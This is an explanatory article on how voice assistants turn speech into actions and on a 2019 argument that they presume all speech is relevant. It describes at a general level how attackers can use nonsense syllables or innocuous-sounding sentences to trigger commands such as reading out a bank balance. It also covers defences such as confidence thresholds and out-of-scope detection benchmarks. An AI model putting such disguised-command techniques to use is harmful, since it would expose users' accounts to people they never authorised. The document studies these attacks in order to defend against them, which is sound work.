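# Why voice assistants assume that speech is meant for them, and how the assumption can be exploited

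## How a voice assistant turns speech into an action

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests, carries them out and replies aloud. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, and Google Assistant with its successor, Gemini for Home. They run on phones, watches and smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones that stand in a kitchen or bedroom all day. People use them to play music, set timers, send messages, buy things and control lights and door locks.

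Most of what people say near a smart speaker is not meant for it. In 2019 the computer scientists Mary Bispham, Ioannis Agrafiotis and Michael Goldsmith argued that assistants understand language too poorly to filter out irrelevant speech, and so must treat any speech directed at them as relevant. An attacker can therefore trigger an action with words that nobody nearby would hear as a command. The argument concerned a design from the 2010s. Many devices still run it, though Amazon, Google and Apple have been replacing it since 2025. The request "what is my current balance", spoken to a smart speaker that can connect to the user's bank, passes through every part of that design.

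### From sound to words

The user first says the wake word, the word or phrase (such as "Alexa" or "OK Google") that makes an assistant start processing speech. Until then, the device continually records and deletes sound, keeping only a short, recent stretch, and a small program checks that stretch for the wake word. The program classifies the sound as either the wake word or anything else, and engineers often represent "anything else" with a "garbage model" of other words and noises. The program sometimes makes mistakes ("a Lexus" can pass for "Alexa"), but it needs little computing power and runs on the device. When it detects the wake word, the device streams the sound that follows to the maker's servers, which do the processing that needs more computing power.

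Speech recognition comes next: turning the sound into written words. The classic method, which spread in the 1980s, starts by cutting the sound into very short slices and describing each slice with a list of numbers. From these a statistical model estimates which phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language, the speaker produced, and a pronunciation dictionary links phonemes to words. Several word sequences will usually fit the sound more or less well. To rank them, the recogniser applies Bayes' rule:

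P(words | sound) = P(sound | words) × P(words) / P(sound)

The left side is the probability that the speaker said these words, given the sound that arrived. P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The recogniser therefore outputs the words that maximise P(sound | words) × P(words).

The first factor measures how well the sound fits the words. The second measures how likely anyone is to say those words, whatever the sound. It comes from a language model, which in older systems was a table of counts from a large body of text. For "what is my current balance", a model that uses the two preceding words multiplies the probabilities of "what", "is" after "what", "my" after "what is", "current" after "is my", and "balance" after "my current".

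Suppose that a running tap blurs the start of the last word, so that the sound fits "valance", a strip of cloth round a bed, three times as well as it fits "balance". With invented figures:

| Candidate | P(sound given words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is my current balance | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.0000002 |
| what is my current valance | 0.06 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000006 |

The rule favours "balance" over "valance" by more than 300 to 1, although the sound alone favoured "valance". This is usually what the user wants, but it gives the wrong word for the rare person who is asking about a valance. Because the rule ranks word sequences against one another, it also yields a best candidate for any sound, including one that contained no words. Rejecting such a sound takes an extra mechanism.

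During the 2010s, deep neural networks replaced earlier methods of estimating both factors. In 2016 Microsoft's researchers reported that their system had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, getting 5.9 per cent of the words wrong. Some later recognisers merge the two factors into one network, but they still favour likely word sequences.

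### From words to an action

The servers now hold the text "what is my current balance". Natural language understanding turns this text into a representation of the speaker's request that the assistant can act on. The step is simpler than its name suggests. Call-centre systems of the 1970s spotted keywords, and the assistants of the 2010s filled in a kind of form, which engineers call a semantic frame.

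The frame has a place for the domain, which is the general subject (here banking), and for the intent, which is one of the actions the assistant can match an utterance to (here "get balance"). It also has slots for the details the action needs, such as which account. A common way to fill the slots is to label each word as the beginning of a slot, inside a slot, or outside all slots. In "what is the balance of my joint savings account", "joint" begins the account slot and "savings" continues it. The words alone don't always show which label is right. In "what is my current balance", "current" probably means "now" and belongs to no slot, but a British customer with a current account and a savings account may mean the current account.

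A classifier picks the intent. A developer supplies sample sentences for each intent, such as "how much money do I have", "check my balance" and "what's in my account" for "get balance". Training converts the samples into weights, numbers that record how strongly each word or short run of words counts for or against each intent. For a new sentence, the classifier adds up the weights to get a total for each intent. A function called softmax then converts the totals into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If "what is my current balance" has totals of 4 for "get balance", 1 for "transfer money" and 0 for "pay bill", the shares are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier picks "get balance".

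Designers use a classifier so that the new sentence need not match any sample word for word. Later versions replaced words with vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together, so "funds" can count towards "get balance" even if no sample contained it. But the shares only compare the intents with one another, so even an unrelated remark about the garden receives shares that add up to 1. Designers therefore add a confidence threshold, a score below which the assistant does not match the utterance to any intent.

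Dialogue management uses the frame to choose what the assistant does next. One part tracks the state of the exchange, and another, the policy, maps each state to an action. In the assistants of the 2010s, the policy was mostly a set of hand-written rules. For example, if the customer has two accounts and the account slot is empty, a rule makes the assistant ask "Which account?" The customer's answer, "the joint one", fills the slot left empty in the previous turn. Once the frame is complete, the assistant queries the bank's computer, puts the figure it receives into a template ("Your balance is ...") and converts the sentence into synthetic speech.

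Researchers had proposed a more flexible system that keeps a running probability for each thing the user might want and learns from users' reactions which action to take. There were too many possible combinations for exact learning to be practical. Hand-written rules were rigid, but they limited errors because the assistant could take only actions that someone had provided for.

### Why the transcript outruns the action

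In this design, an assistant can transcribe far more sentences than it can act on. The recogniser learns from recordings and ordinary text, both of which are plentiful. Its vocabulary has to cover nearly the whole language because people dictate messages and request web searches, which can contain anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word strings. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

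An intent exists only if somebody has written the code for an action and supplied sentences to go with it. By April 2019 Alexa offered more than 90,000 "skills", the add-on functions that outside developers write, but that number is still tiny compared with the range of things people say.

Some sentences therefore fail even though their meaning is plain. Amazon's *Use LLMs to improve accuracy in your Interaction Model skill*, a guide for developers, describes a trivia game that marks the correct answer "I think it's 40" wrong because the developer had not listed that wording among the accepted responses. Other sentences trigger the wrong action. Siri once recognized the words of a question about a gambling problem but missed its purpose, and gave directions to a casino. Misunderstandings made up the largest share of assistants' mistakes in those years, ahead of transcription errors.

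### Language models in place of intent classifiers

Amazon announced a rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, attributes the old version's limits to "pattern matching and intent classification". Developers had to anticipate users' phrases and maintain long lists of them, and users had to remember formulas such as "Alexa, ask this skill to do that". For Alexa+, a developer exposes an API, a defined way for one program to call another, and a large language model interprets the user's wording.

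A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. The factor P(words) in the old recogniser also predicted the next word, but on a vastly smaller scale. To make a large language model act, engineers give it the user's request together with written descriptions of the available functions. The model outputs text, and when that text is a function call, ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. If a bank offered Alexa+ a balance function, "what is my current balance" would lead the model to write a call to that function, and then a reply using the figure it returned. "Have I got enough for the rent" would lead to the same call, even though no developer had listed that phrase.

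Amazon groups the functions into "experts", which it describes as sets of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions. According to ZenML, a software vendor that summarised a talk by Amazon's engineers, the model selects an expert, then one of that expert's APIs, and then the values that the API requires. For "let me know when Daisy doesn't get fed by noon", the right expert might be the one for notifications, reminders or the calendar. The engineers called this choice the most critical and difficult step, since a wrong one is almost impossible to repair later. The structure resembles the old frame, with the expert in place of the domain, the API in place of the intent and the values in place of the slots. However, it no longer has sample sentences or a ready-made table of scores across all intents. Engineers can extract probabilities from a language model, but these apply to the next piece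 of text rather than to a fixed list of actions.

The set of possible actions is also less fixed. According to Amazon, the model can chain several calls, so that one request books a restaurant table and texts the plan to a friend, and Alexa+ can operate a company's website as a person would if the company offers no API. The old rules were predictable, but Amazon concedes in the same account that language models are not and may answer the same question differently each time. That is tolerable in a chat but much less so when controlling a house. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk on Alexa+, lists balancing determinism with conversational creativity among the four main problems its engineers faced.

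Google's replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays began its early-access release in October 2025. Google's *Gemini for Home* contrasts the "rigid, specific commands" of the past with requests such as "I'm about to cook, can you turn on the lights by the stove". If someone says this upstairs, the assistant is supposed to switch on the lights in the kitchen below. The first half of the sentence makes no request, but it now affects what the assistant does. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a setting called Continued Conversation keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer, so the user can reply without repeating the wake word. In August 2026 that help page still described the assistant as in early access, in 20 countries, and warned that a home that had switched could not go back.

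Apple came last. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next Apple Foundation Models, the language models behind Apple's AI features, would be based on Google's Gemini models. In June, Apple (2026) presented the result as Siri AI, which it described as "rebuilt from the ground up". A component called the system orchestrator connects the models to the user's data and to actions in apps. Apple released Siri AI as a beta on 14 September 2026.

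The three companies are at different stages of replacing their older systems. In October, Amazon (2026) said that "hundreds of millions" of people were using the new Alexa. Siri AI was still unavailable that month on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union, according to an Apple notice reproduced in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026). It was also missing from Apple's new smart speaker in mid-November. MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026) notes that the speaker has 2 gigabytes of memory and that Siri AI needs at least 8, so some requests will have to go through a nearby iPhone or iPad. Arguments about the assistants of 2019 are therefore still partly about devices in people's homes.

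### Models that take sound directly

All the designs so far can work from a transcript, which one component produces and another interprets. An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound as input without a separate transcription step. An encoder converts short slices of sound into the same kind of vectors the model uses for pieces of text, and the model produces its output from sound and text together. Its output can then be influenced by things a plain transcript discards, such as tone of voice, hesitation, a second speaker or the acoustics of a television. But designers can no longer inspect the words before the system acts on them.

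Apple has moved some way in this direction. Its most powerful on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses between 1 and 4 billion of them at a time. Apple calls the model "natively multimodal", meaning that it handles more than text, and uses it for dictation and for Siri's more expressive voices. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges preferred the new model's dictation 44.7 per cent of the time and the previous system's 17.6 per cent of the time. Dictation still produces a transcript, though, and it is unclear from Apple's description whether Siri AI interprets a spoken request from the audio or from a transcript.

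## Shared context and why an assistant takes it for granted

Two people talking about money don't have to explain that "balance" means a sum in an account. That meaning is part of their shared context, which is what a speaker and listener both take for granted about the subject and purpose of their conversation. Linguists call this common ground. The presumption of relevance is a listener's working assumption that a remark bears on the conversation. The 2019 argument about voice assistants depends on both ideas, which come from research on how people talk to each other.

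### Cooperation and relevance between people

The classic account is *Logic and Conversation* by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975). Grice observed that remarks in a conversation are normally connected, because the people taking part recognise a common purpose, or at least an agreed direction, that makes some remarks unsuitable at each stage. His cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He divided more specific maxims into four groups: Quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs and no more), Quality (try to say what is true), Manner (speak clearly) and Relation, which has a single maxim, "Be relevant". To illustrate relevance, Grice noted that someone mixing the ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth would be useful later.

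Listeners use these expectations to work out what speakers mean. In one of Grice's examples, A asks B how a friend who works in a bank is getting on. B replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison, taken alone, has nothing to do with the question, but A presumes that it is relevant and looks for a connection, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Requests often work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that when someone asks "Could you close the door?", the hearer usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes". Grice wrote his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but he conceded that this was too narrow. The scheme also had to cover attempts to direct what other people do, which is the purpose of most speech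 to an assistant.

Listeners rely on Grice's presumption only "in the absence of indications to the contrary". A speaker who openly breaks a maxim usually prompts the listener to look for a hidden meaning, but one who breaks it quietly is, in Grice's words, "liable to mislead".

The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber kept the expectation of relevance but dropped the cooperative principle. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines a remark as relevant to a person if it combines with what that person already believes to yield conclusions worth having. Its relevance increases with the number of such conclusions and decreases with the effort needed to process it. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is on the menu. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat"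 because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which gives her the same information but requires her to do arithmetic.

Wilson and Sperber limit this presumption to ostensive stimuli, signals that a person designs to attract someone's attention and focus it on a meaning. A host who happens to notice a guest's empty glass may conclude that the guest might like another drink. If the guest waves the glass at the host, the conclusion is much safer. Such a signal leads the audience to presume that it is worth the effort of processing and is the most relevant one the communicator was able and willing to give. The listener then tries interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind, and stops when one is relevant enough or when the listener has to abandon the expectation of relevance.

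Liars rely on this as much as honest people do, because they also need the audience to pay attention. Wilson and Sperber therefore distinguish understanding from trust. An audience understands a speaker when it recognises what the speaker wants it to believe, even if it decides not to believe it.

### What people do when relevance fails

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called the work of maintaining shared context "grounding". In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), they explain that a speaker presents an utterance, but the contribution is complete only when the listener has given evidence of understanding it. The goal is for both people to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

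Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in: not noticing that the speaker said anything, noticing only that the speaker said something, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. In one recorded conversation, a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car, but stumbled over the last word. She replied "have a car?" and answered no only after he confirmed it. She had apparently understood the first part of the question but merely heard the end, and she asked because she could tell the difference.

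A listener can also ignore a remark, as train passengers do with a stranger's telephone call. Clark and Brennan note that before a conversation starts, the listener has to notice the speaker and accept that the words are meant for them. This takes almost no effort face to face.

Speakers look for positive signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention or a fitting reply, and don't simply rely on the absence of complaint. How strong a sign they want depends on what they are doing. Few people would repeat a piece of gossip back to the person telling it, but in a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time.

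### The argument in six steps

Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, packed their argument into one dense paragraph. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Assistants cannot process the whole of human language.
2. So they cannot reliably separate relevant from irrelevant input.
3. So they must assume that all input directed at them is relevant.
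4. So their understanding depends on a context shared with the speaker.
5. An attacker does not share that context.
6. So an attacker can mislead the assistant.

An intent classifier holds no beliefs about the people who talk to it, so it does not literally assume that speech is meant for it. The paper attributes the assumption to the "design principles" of assistants. Designers expected that whoever spoke to the device would be trying to communicate with it, so they built software that worked well when this was true and had little means of detecting when it was false.

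Speech recognition relies on the same expectation. The recogniser's language model corrects mishearings only if speakers are trying to say something likely. Bispham and colleagues point out that the model can also help an attacker who uses meaningless syllables. If the recogniser mistakes one syllable for the first word of a command, the language model raises the probability of the words that usually follow, so the recogniser is more likely to mistake the next syllables for the rest of the command.

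As evidence that assistants understood language poorly, Bispham and colleagues cite an exchange with Siri published in *Conceptual Alignment*, by the neuroscientists Stolk, Verhagen and Toni. The user mentions liking to fish at the river bank, and Siri replies "Got it". When the user then asks where to find a nice bank, Siri recommends a branch of Wells Fargo.

Bispham and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise that "bank" meant "river bank". The exchange suggests a slightly different failure, in which Siri did not carry the river over from one turn to the next. Heard alone, a request for a nice bank is most naturally a request for a financial one, so Siri's answer was wrong only in light of the previous sentence. People also treat acknowledgements like "Got it" as a sign of understanding, but here it did not indicate any.

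In 2016, Stolk and colleagues argued that faster processing and more pattern detectors were unlikely to fix such failures. They held that people build a temporary set of shared concepts as they talk and use it to interpret each new remark, while the assistants of the time relied on statistical regularities in their training examples. This was before assistants ran on large language models, which can take earlier turns of a conversation as input. Later evidence is needed to show how far this overcomes the limitation they described.

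For an assistant of the 2010s, the "shared context" in step 4 is more limited than what Clark and Brennan described, and a developer fixes it in advance. A banking skill, for example, treats whatever it receives as talk about banking on every turn. This usually works because a customer who has just opened the bank's skill wants to do some banking.

People use context so easily that they rarely notice doing it. Bispham and colleagues quote the psychologist George Miller, who pointed out that people who hear "He nailed the board across the window" don't notice that "board" has other meanings, because only one of them reaches awareness. For the same reason, a bystander who hears a hidden command as an ordinary sentence is unlikely to think of the sense that triggers the assistant.

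### Whether an unsure assistant has to say yes

Step 2 of the argument does not follow from step 1 alone, because a listener who knows little of a language can often tell when something is beyond what they know. A tourist with fifty words of Greek can't follow the conversation at the next table but knows that it isn't the waiter asking about coffee. Step 2 also requires the assumption that an assistant gets no usable signal when an utterance is outside what it can handle. That was plausible for an intent classifier, whose shares add up to 1 whatever the input, but it is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it by measuring how well such systems recognise out-of-scope utterances.

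The move from step 2 to step 3 is weaker. Bispham and colleagues write that assistants have "no choice but to assume" that a speaker means something relevant, but a system that can't tell relevant from irrelevant speech could instead reject doubtful input or ask the speaker to clarify. Their paper describes one way to reject it: developers of Alexa skills could include an optional component called FallbackIntent, which applies a confidence threshold. A skill without it accepts any utterance and matches it to one of its actions, so step 3 is strictly true only of those skills. Their test skill included FallbackIntent, and it rejected some unrelated sentences but accepted others.

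Bispham's doctoral thesis, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (2020), argues that the methods for telling valid from invalid input were so crude that a higher threshold might also reject genuine requests and make the assistant less usable. This is a sound point, but it shows that a low threshold is a trade-off rather than a necessity, and the right balance depends on the action requested.

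Suppose that p is the probability that an utterance was a genuine request, A the cost of a false accept (acting on speech that was no command) and R the cost of a false reject (refusing speech that was one). Acting then costs (1 − p) × A on average, and refusing costs p × R. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > A / (A + R)

As an invented example, suppose ignoring a genuine request does 5 units of harm and playing an unwanted song does 1. The assistant should then play the song whenever p, the probability that the request is genuine, is above about 0.17. If an unwanted payment does 95 units of harm, the assistant should pay only when p is above 0.95. Bispham's point about usability therefore supports a permissive setting for music much better than for banking, and gives no reason to treat all input alike.

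Asking the user may be better than acting or refusing. Suppose a question uses up 1 unit of the user's patience, and p for a payment is 0.9. The average loss would be 9.5 from acting and 4.5 from refusing, so the assistant should ask. The callers to directory enquiries made a similar calculation when they spent a few extra seconds reading a number back. But asking helps only if the user is the one who answers, and an attacker who can speak to the device may be able to answer too.

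Bispham's argument is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the assistant doesn't have p. It has only a confidence score, which measures how closely an utterance resembles the sample sentences for an intent. Among ordinary customers, a high score usually goes with a genuine request, but an attacker looks for sentences that score highly and mean something else to people. A higher threshold leaves fewer such sentences, but those that remain are still accepted because they closely resemble the samples.

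Step 3 therefore holds in a weaker form. Designers who want an easy-going assistant will let it act on doubtful input, and a score threshold does not reliably stop someone who chooses sentences to pass it. This weaker form still supports the argument's conclusion, at least for assistants that rely on such scores.

### What "directed" and "relevant" mean

In the original wording, assistants "need to assume that all input directed to them is relevant". Speech "directed to" a device may be speech that reaches its microphone, or speech that the speaker meant for it. "Relevant" may mean that the assistant has a matching action, or that the speaker intended a request. The sentence therefore has four readings:

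| "Directed" | "Relevant" | What the assumption would be | How it fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the microphone | Within the assistant's range | All speech the device picks up asks for something it can do | False, and a confidence threshold exists because it is false |
| Reaches the microphone | Intended as a request | All speech the device picks up is a request | False in general, but close to how devices treat speech after the wake word |
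| Meant for the device | Within the assistant's range | People ask an assistant only for things it can do | False, since users often ask for things it can't do |
| Meant for the device | Intended as a request | Commands that people give the device are requests | True, but of no use to an attacker |

The argument works best on the second reading, restricted to speech that follows the wake word and resembles a request. In that case, the assistant assumes that somebody was making a request, and designers had a decent reason to build on this. Saying "Alexa" is much like waving an empty glass: it claims the listener's attention, and the listener may fairly presume that something relevant will follow. It also gets the listener to accept that the words are for him or her, which is the role Clark and Brennan assign to the opening of a conversation.

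The program that listens for the wake word detects only a sound, and a television can produce that sound without anyone addressing the device. Researchers have therefore tried to use other signs to detect when speech is meant for the device. Bispham and colleagues did not cover wake-word detection in their test on Alexa. They acknowledged as a limitation that a real attacker would first have to say or imitate the wake word and then open the banking skill.

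The claim that the assistant is wrong about relevance is also less clear when an attacker is involved. Someone might play a recorded sentence about fruit to make a smart speaker read out a bank balance. This person means the sentence for the device, so in that sense it is addressed speech, and it is relevant. The authors write that assistants must assume any speaker "intends to communicate a relevant meaning", and this attacker arguably does.

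Step 5, that the attacker does not share the context, is also only half right. The attacker may know the subject very well, including that the skill deals with balances and bills, which words it responds to, and perhaps even some of the sample sentences. Without some of this knowledge, finding the right sentence would be largely guesswork. But the attacker does not share a purpose with the user, so the part of shared context that fails here is Grice's common purpose. The people in the room hear the sentence against a different background, say a cookery programme, and take it to be about fruit. The attack works only if the assistant hears a command and the people do not.

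### Cooperation against the security rule

Bispham offers one piece of evidence that designers built on Grice's work. Google's guidelines for developers of Conversation Actions, which were add-ons for Google Assistant, recommended following his maxims. The thesis quotes the maxim of truthfulness, "only say things which are true", but the argument needs the maxim of relevance. An attacker who triggers a payment with a disguised version of "Pay my bill" has not broken a rule about truth, because the command is neither true nor false.

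For developers, a rule about what to say applies most naturally to their software's replies, and it tells them little about how to treat what users say. Google's guidelines suggest that the company had cooperative conversation in mind, but they are weak evidence that its designers presumed all input to be relevant. The behaviour of an Alexa skill without FallbackIntent is better evidence of such a presumption. A developer who followed Grice closely would also have had to let the software stop presuming cooperation, since listeners in Grice's account do so when they see signs against it.

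Security engineers have a rule to distrust user input, and Bispham, citing a 2016 note from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, remarks that the flexible design of assistants conflicts with it. A web form that asks for a date of birth should reject anything that isn't a date, even though nearly everyone who fills it in is honest. If the program behind the form tried to make some sense of every entry, a dishonest person could look for one that it would misread to their advantage. A voice assistant's selling point is that it tries to make some sense of whatever it hears. Each new phrasing it accepts saves honest users trouble, but may also give an attacker another sentence to try.

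People can be cooperative and suspicious at the same time. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, claimed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation because they depend so heavily on what others tell them. The researchers thought the main problem was other people's interests and honesty more than their competence. A speaker's interests often overlap with the listener's but rarely match them exactly. A bank clerk who understands the instruction "move it all to this account" may still ask for identification.

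Wilson and Sperber's separation of understanding from trust suggests that an assistant could interpret words generously, then decide separately whether to act on them. In the 2010s design, an intent match could lead straight to an action unless a developer had added a check, so the assistant's best guess about meaning also served as permission. Separating the two decisions would let the assistant interpret speech cooperatively without loosening its security rule. It could still mistake a remark about fruit for a question about an account balance, but that mistake alone would not give access to the account.

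## Recognising speech outside the assistant's range of tasks

For her doctoral thesis, Bispham built a dummy banking skill for Alexa that could only give a balance, list transactions and pay a bill. Without FallbackIntent, the optional component that applies a confidence threshold, the skill matched the single word "hedgehogs" to one of its banking actions, but it rejected the word as outside its scope when FallbackIntent was switched on.

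For this skill, then, the assumption of relevance was a default that a developer could change. The option was fairly new. Amazon introduced it in July 2018, when *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (Jeffress, 2018) recommended it for steering customers back to requests that the skill could handle. It worked only in English at first, and German was added that November. French, Spanish, Italian and Japanese followed a year later, according to *The Built-In FallbackIntent, PhoneNumber Slot (Beta), and Ordinal Slot (Beta)* (Viscuso, 2019). Amazon's *Tips for Using Built-in Intents for Your Skill*, last updated in November 2023, still describes the fallback intent as optional but warns that it will soon be compulsory.

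An out-of-scope utterance asks for nothing the assistant can do. "Hedgehogs" is an extreme case, since it asks for nothing at all. More often, a customer makes a sensible request that no developer has provided for, such as asking the banking skill when the local branch opens. Scope depends only on content, so if a woman asks her husband "what is my current balance?", her question is in scope. The assistant needs other evidence to tell that she wasn't talking to it.

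### Three ways to reject an utterance

The simplest method is a confidence threshold, which rejects speech unless one intent gets a large enough share. Softmax converts the scores for the intents into shares that add up to 1, so even "hedgehogs" gets a share for each banking intent. Suppose the word hardly resembles any sample sentence and scores 0.2 for "get balance", 0.1 for "list transactions" and 0 for "pay bill" (invented figures). The shares are then 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. A skill with no threshold acts on "get balance", while a skill with a threshold of 0.7 rejects the word because the largest share is only 0.37.

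However, a share measures only how far one intent is ahead of the others. In "I lost my balance on the stairs", one word counts heavily towards "get balance" and nothing counts towards the other two intents. If the totals are 3, 0 and 0, "get balance" gets a share of 0.91 and the sentence passes.

Alternatively, a designer can add an intent for sentences that the assistant should turn away and train the classifier on examples of them. The classifier can then assign "hedgehogs" to that intent. Suitable examples are hard to collect because irrelevant sentences, unlike questions about a balance, don't resemble one another, so a few hundred leave most kinds out. Some designers use two classifiers, one to decide whether an utterance is in scope and another to pick the intent.

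The third method represents each training sentence as a vector and rejects a new sentence if its vector is too far from all of them. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) describes a recent version that learns boundaries around clusters of examples. Such a system would reject "Hedgehogs" because it is far from every banking sentence, whichever intent is nearest.

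Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, combined distance with a language model for a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of exchanges a day. Their software learns a set of reference points from the training sentences and tries to rebuild each new sentence's vector from them. A large error suggests that nothing in the training data was much like the new sentence. The software then passes the sentence to a language model, which chooses between the three likeliest intents and "out of scope".

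### What a stricter threshold costs

An assistant's designers still have to decide how high a score, or how short a distance, is good enough. In a hypothetical example, the assistant receives 950 genuine requests and 50 irrelevant utterances, and they are choosing between two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests rejected, out of 950 | 19 | 114 |
| Irrelevant utterances accepted, out of 50 | 15 | 2 |
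| Irrelevant share of everything accepted | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The high threshold prevents 13 false accepts and causes 95 more false rejects, or about seven for each false accept prevented. It is worth having only if a false accept does more than about seven times as much harm as a false reject.

The previous section used invented penalties of 5 units for ignoring a genuine request, 1 for playing an unwanted song and 95 for making an unwanted payment. If all the requests are for music, the penalties total 110 units with the low threshold and 572 with the high one. If they are all for payments, the totals are 1,520 and 760. An assistant should therefore use different thresholds for different actions. Amazon lets developers of English and German skills set the sensitivity of FallbackIntent to low, medium or high, but not separately for each action, so a banking skill has to use the same setting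 for reading out a balance as for paying a bill.

The choice of threshold also depends on how much of the incoming speech is irrelevant. In one of the public test sets that Zaera and colleagues used, which came from an online gaming company's chatbot, about 68 per cent of the utterances were out of scope. With the same proportion in the invented example, 680 of the 1,000 utterances would be irrelevant. At the same error rates, the low threshold would accept 204 of them along with about 314 genuine requests, so nearly two fifths of the assistant's actions would be responses to irrelevant speech.

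That gaming chatbot also shows how large the trade-off can be in practice. An earlier method caught 95 per cent of the out-of-scope utterances but handled only 41 per cent of the in-scope ones correctly. Zaera and colleagues' method caught 75 per cent and handled 56 per cent correctly.

### The CLINC150 benchmark

Before 2019, most public test sets for intent classifiers contained no out-of-scope sentences, so they could not be used to test how well a classifier rejected them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced a collection that included such sentences, now known as CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They paid online workers to write short requests like those people make to an assistant, and gathered 22,500 for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 sentences for training,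 20 for tuning and 30 for testing.

The dataset also includes 1,200 out-of-scope requests, 1,000 of which were kept for the test. Some were sentences that workers had written for one of the 150 intents but that didn't fit any of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics taken from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69 per cent of the sentences written for prompts aimed outside the system's scope fell outside it, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them. The resulting requests look ordinary, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

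The main measure is out-of-scope recall, the percentage of out-of-scope requests that a system rejects. Larson and colleagues preferred it to counting false rejects because they thought giving a wrong answer was worse than asking the user to try again. The strongest classifier in the test was BERT, a neural network trained to fill in missing words and then adjusted for the task. Rasa and Google's DialogFlow were platforms for building assistants.

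| System and method | In-scope requests matched correctly | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra intent with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra intent with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, two stages | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| DialogFlow, threshold | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa, extra intent with 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

Rasa had the best recall in the study, at 66 per cent, but still accepted 340 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests. More out-of-scope training examples helped, but they were expensive to produce. Thresholds were sometimes erratic. When Larson and colleagues halved the number of training sentences per intent, recall with Rasa's threshold fell from 31 per cent to 1 per cent.

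These results largely support the second step of the 2019 argument, that assistants could not reliably separate relevant from irrelevant input. The classifiers missed at least a third of ordinary irrelevant requests, which is too many to call them reliable. They could partly tell the two apart, since they rejected far more out-of-scope requests than in-scope ones.

### Results for language models

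Language models have since done much better on this benchmark. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the list of intents and let it answer that a request was out of scope. It reached a recall of 85.6 per cent without any training on the task, compared with 58.1 per cent for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT that they had trained on CLINC150's examples.

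More mistakes on genuine requests partly offset this gain. Rodrigues and Vas's figures imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Haiku matched 89.2 per cent of in-scope requests to the right intent, compared with 96.0 per cent for RoBERTa.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured the threshold trade-off on 800 requests from CLINC150. Most of their systems were "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. They set each model's threshold to keep its errors on in-scope requests near 5 per cent. Jev, a commercial model, then accepted 92 per cent of in-scope requests and 31 per cent of out-of-scope ones. Kev-9B, an open model, accepted only 1.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests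 but rejected 39 per cent of in-scope ones.

When Rafe and Das added an explicit "out of scope" option to the list, Jev's false accepts fell from 31 to 19.5 per cent, and it still accepted 92.5 per cent of in-scope requests. The option resembles the extra intent of 2019, but it needs a description instead of a collection of irrelevant sentences. It helped some models much less, and several smaller ones chose it for at most 16.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests.

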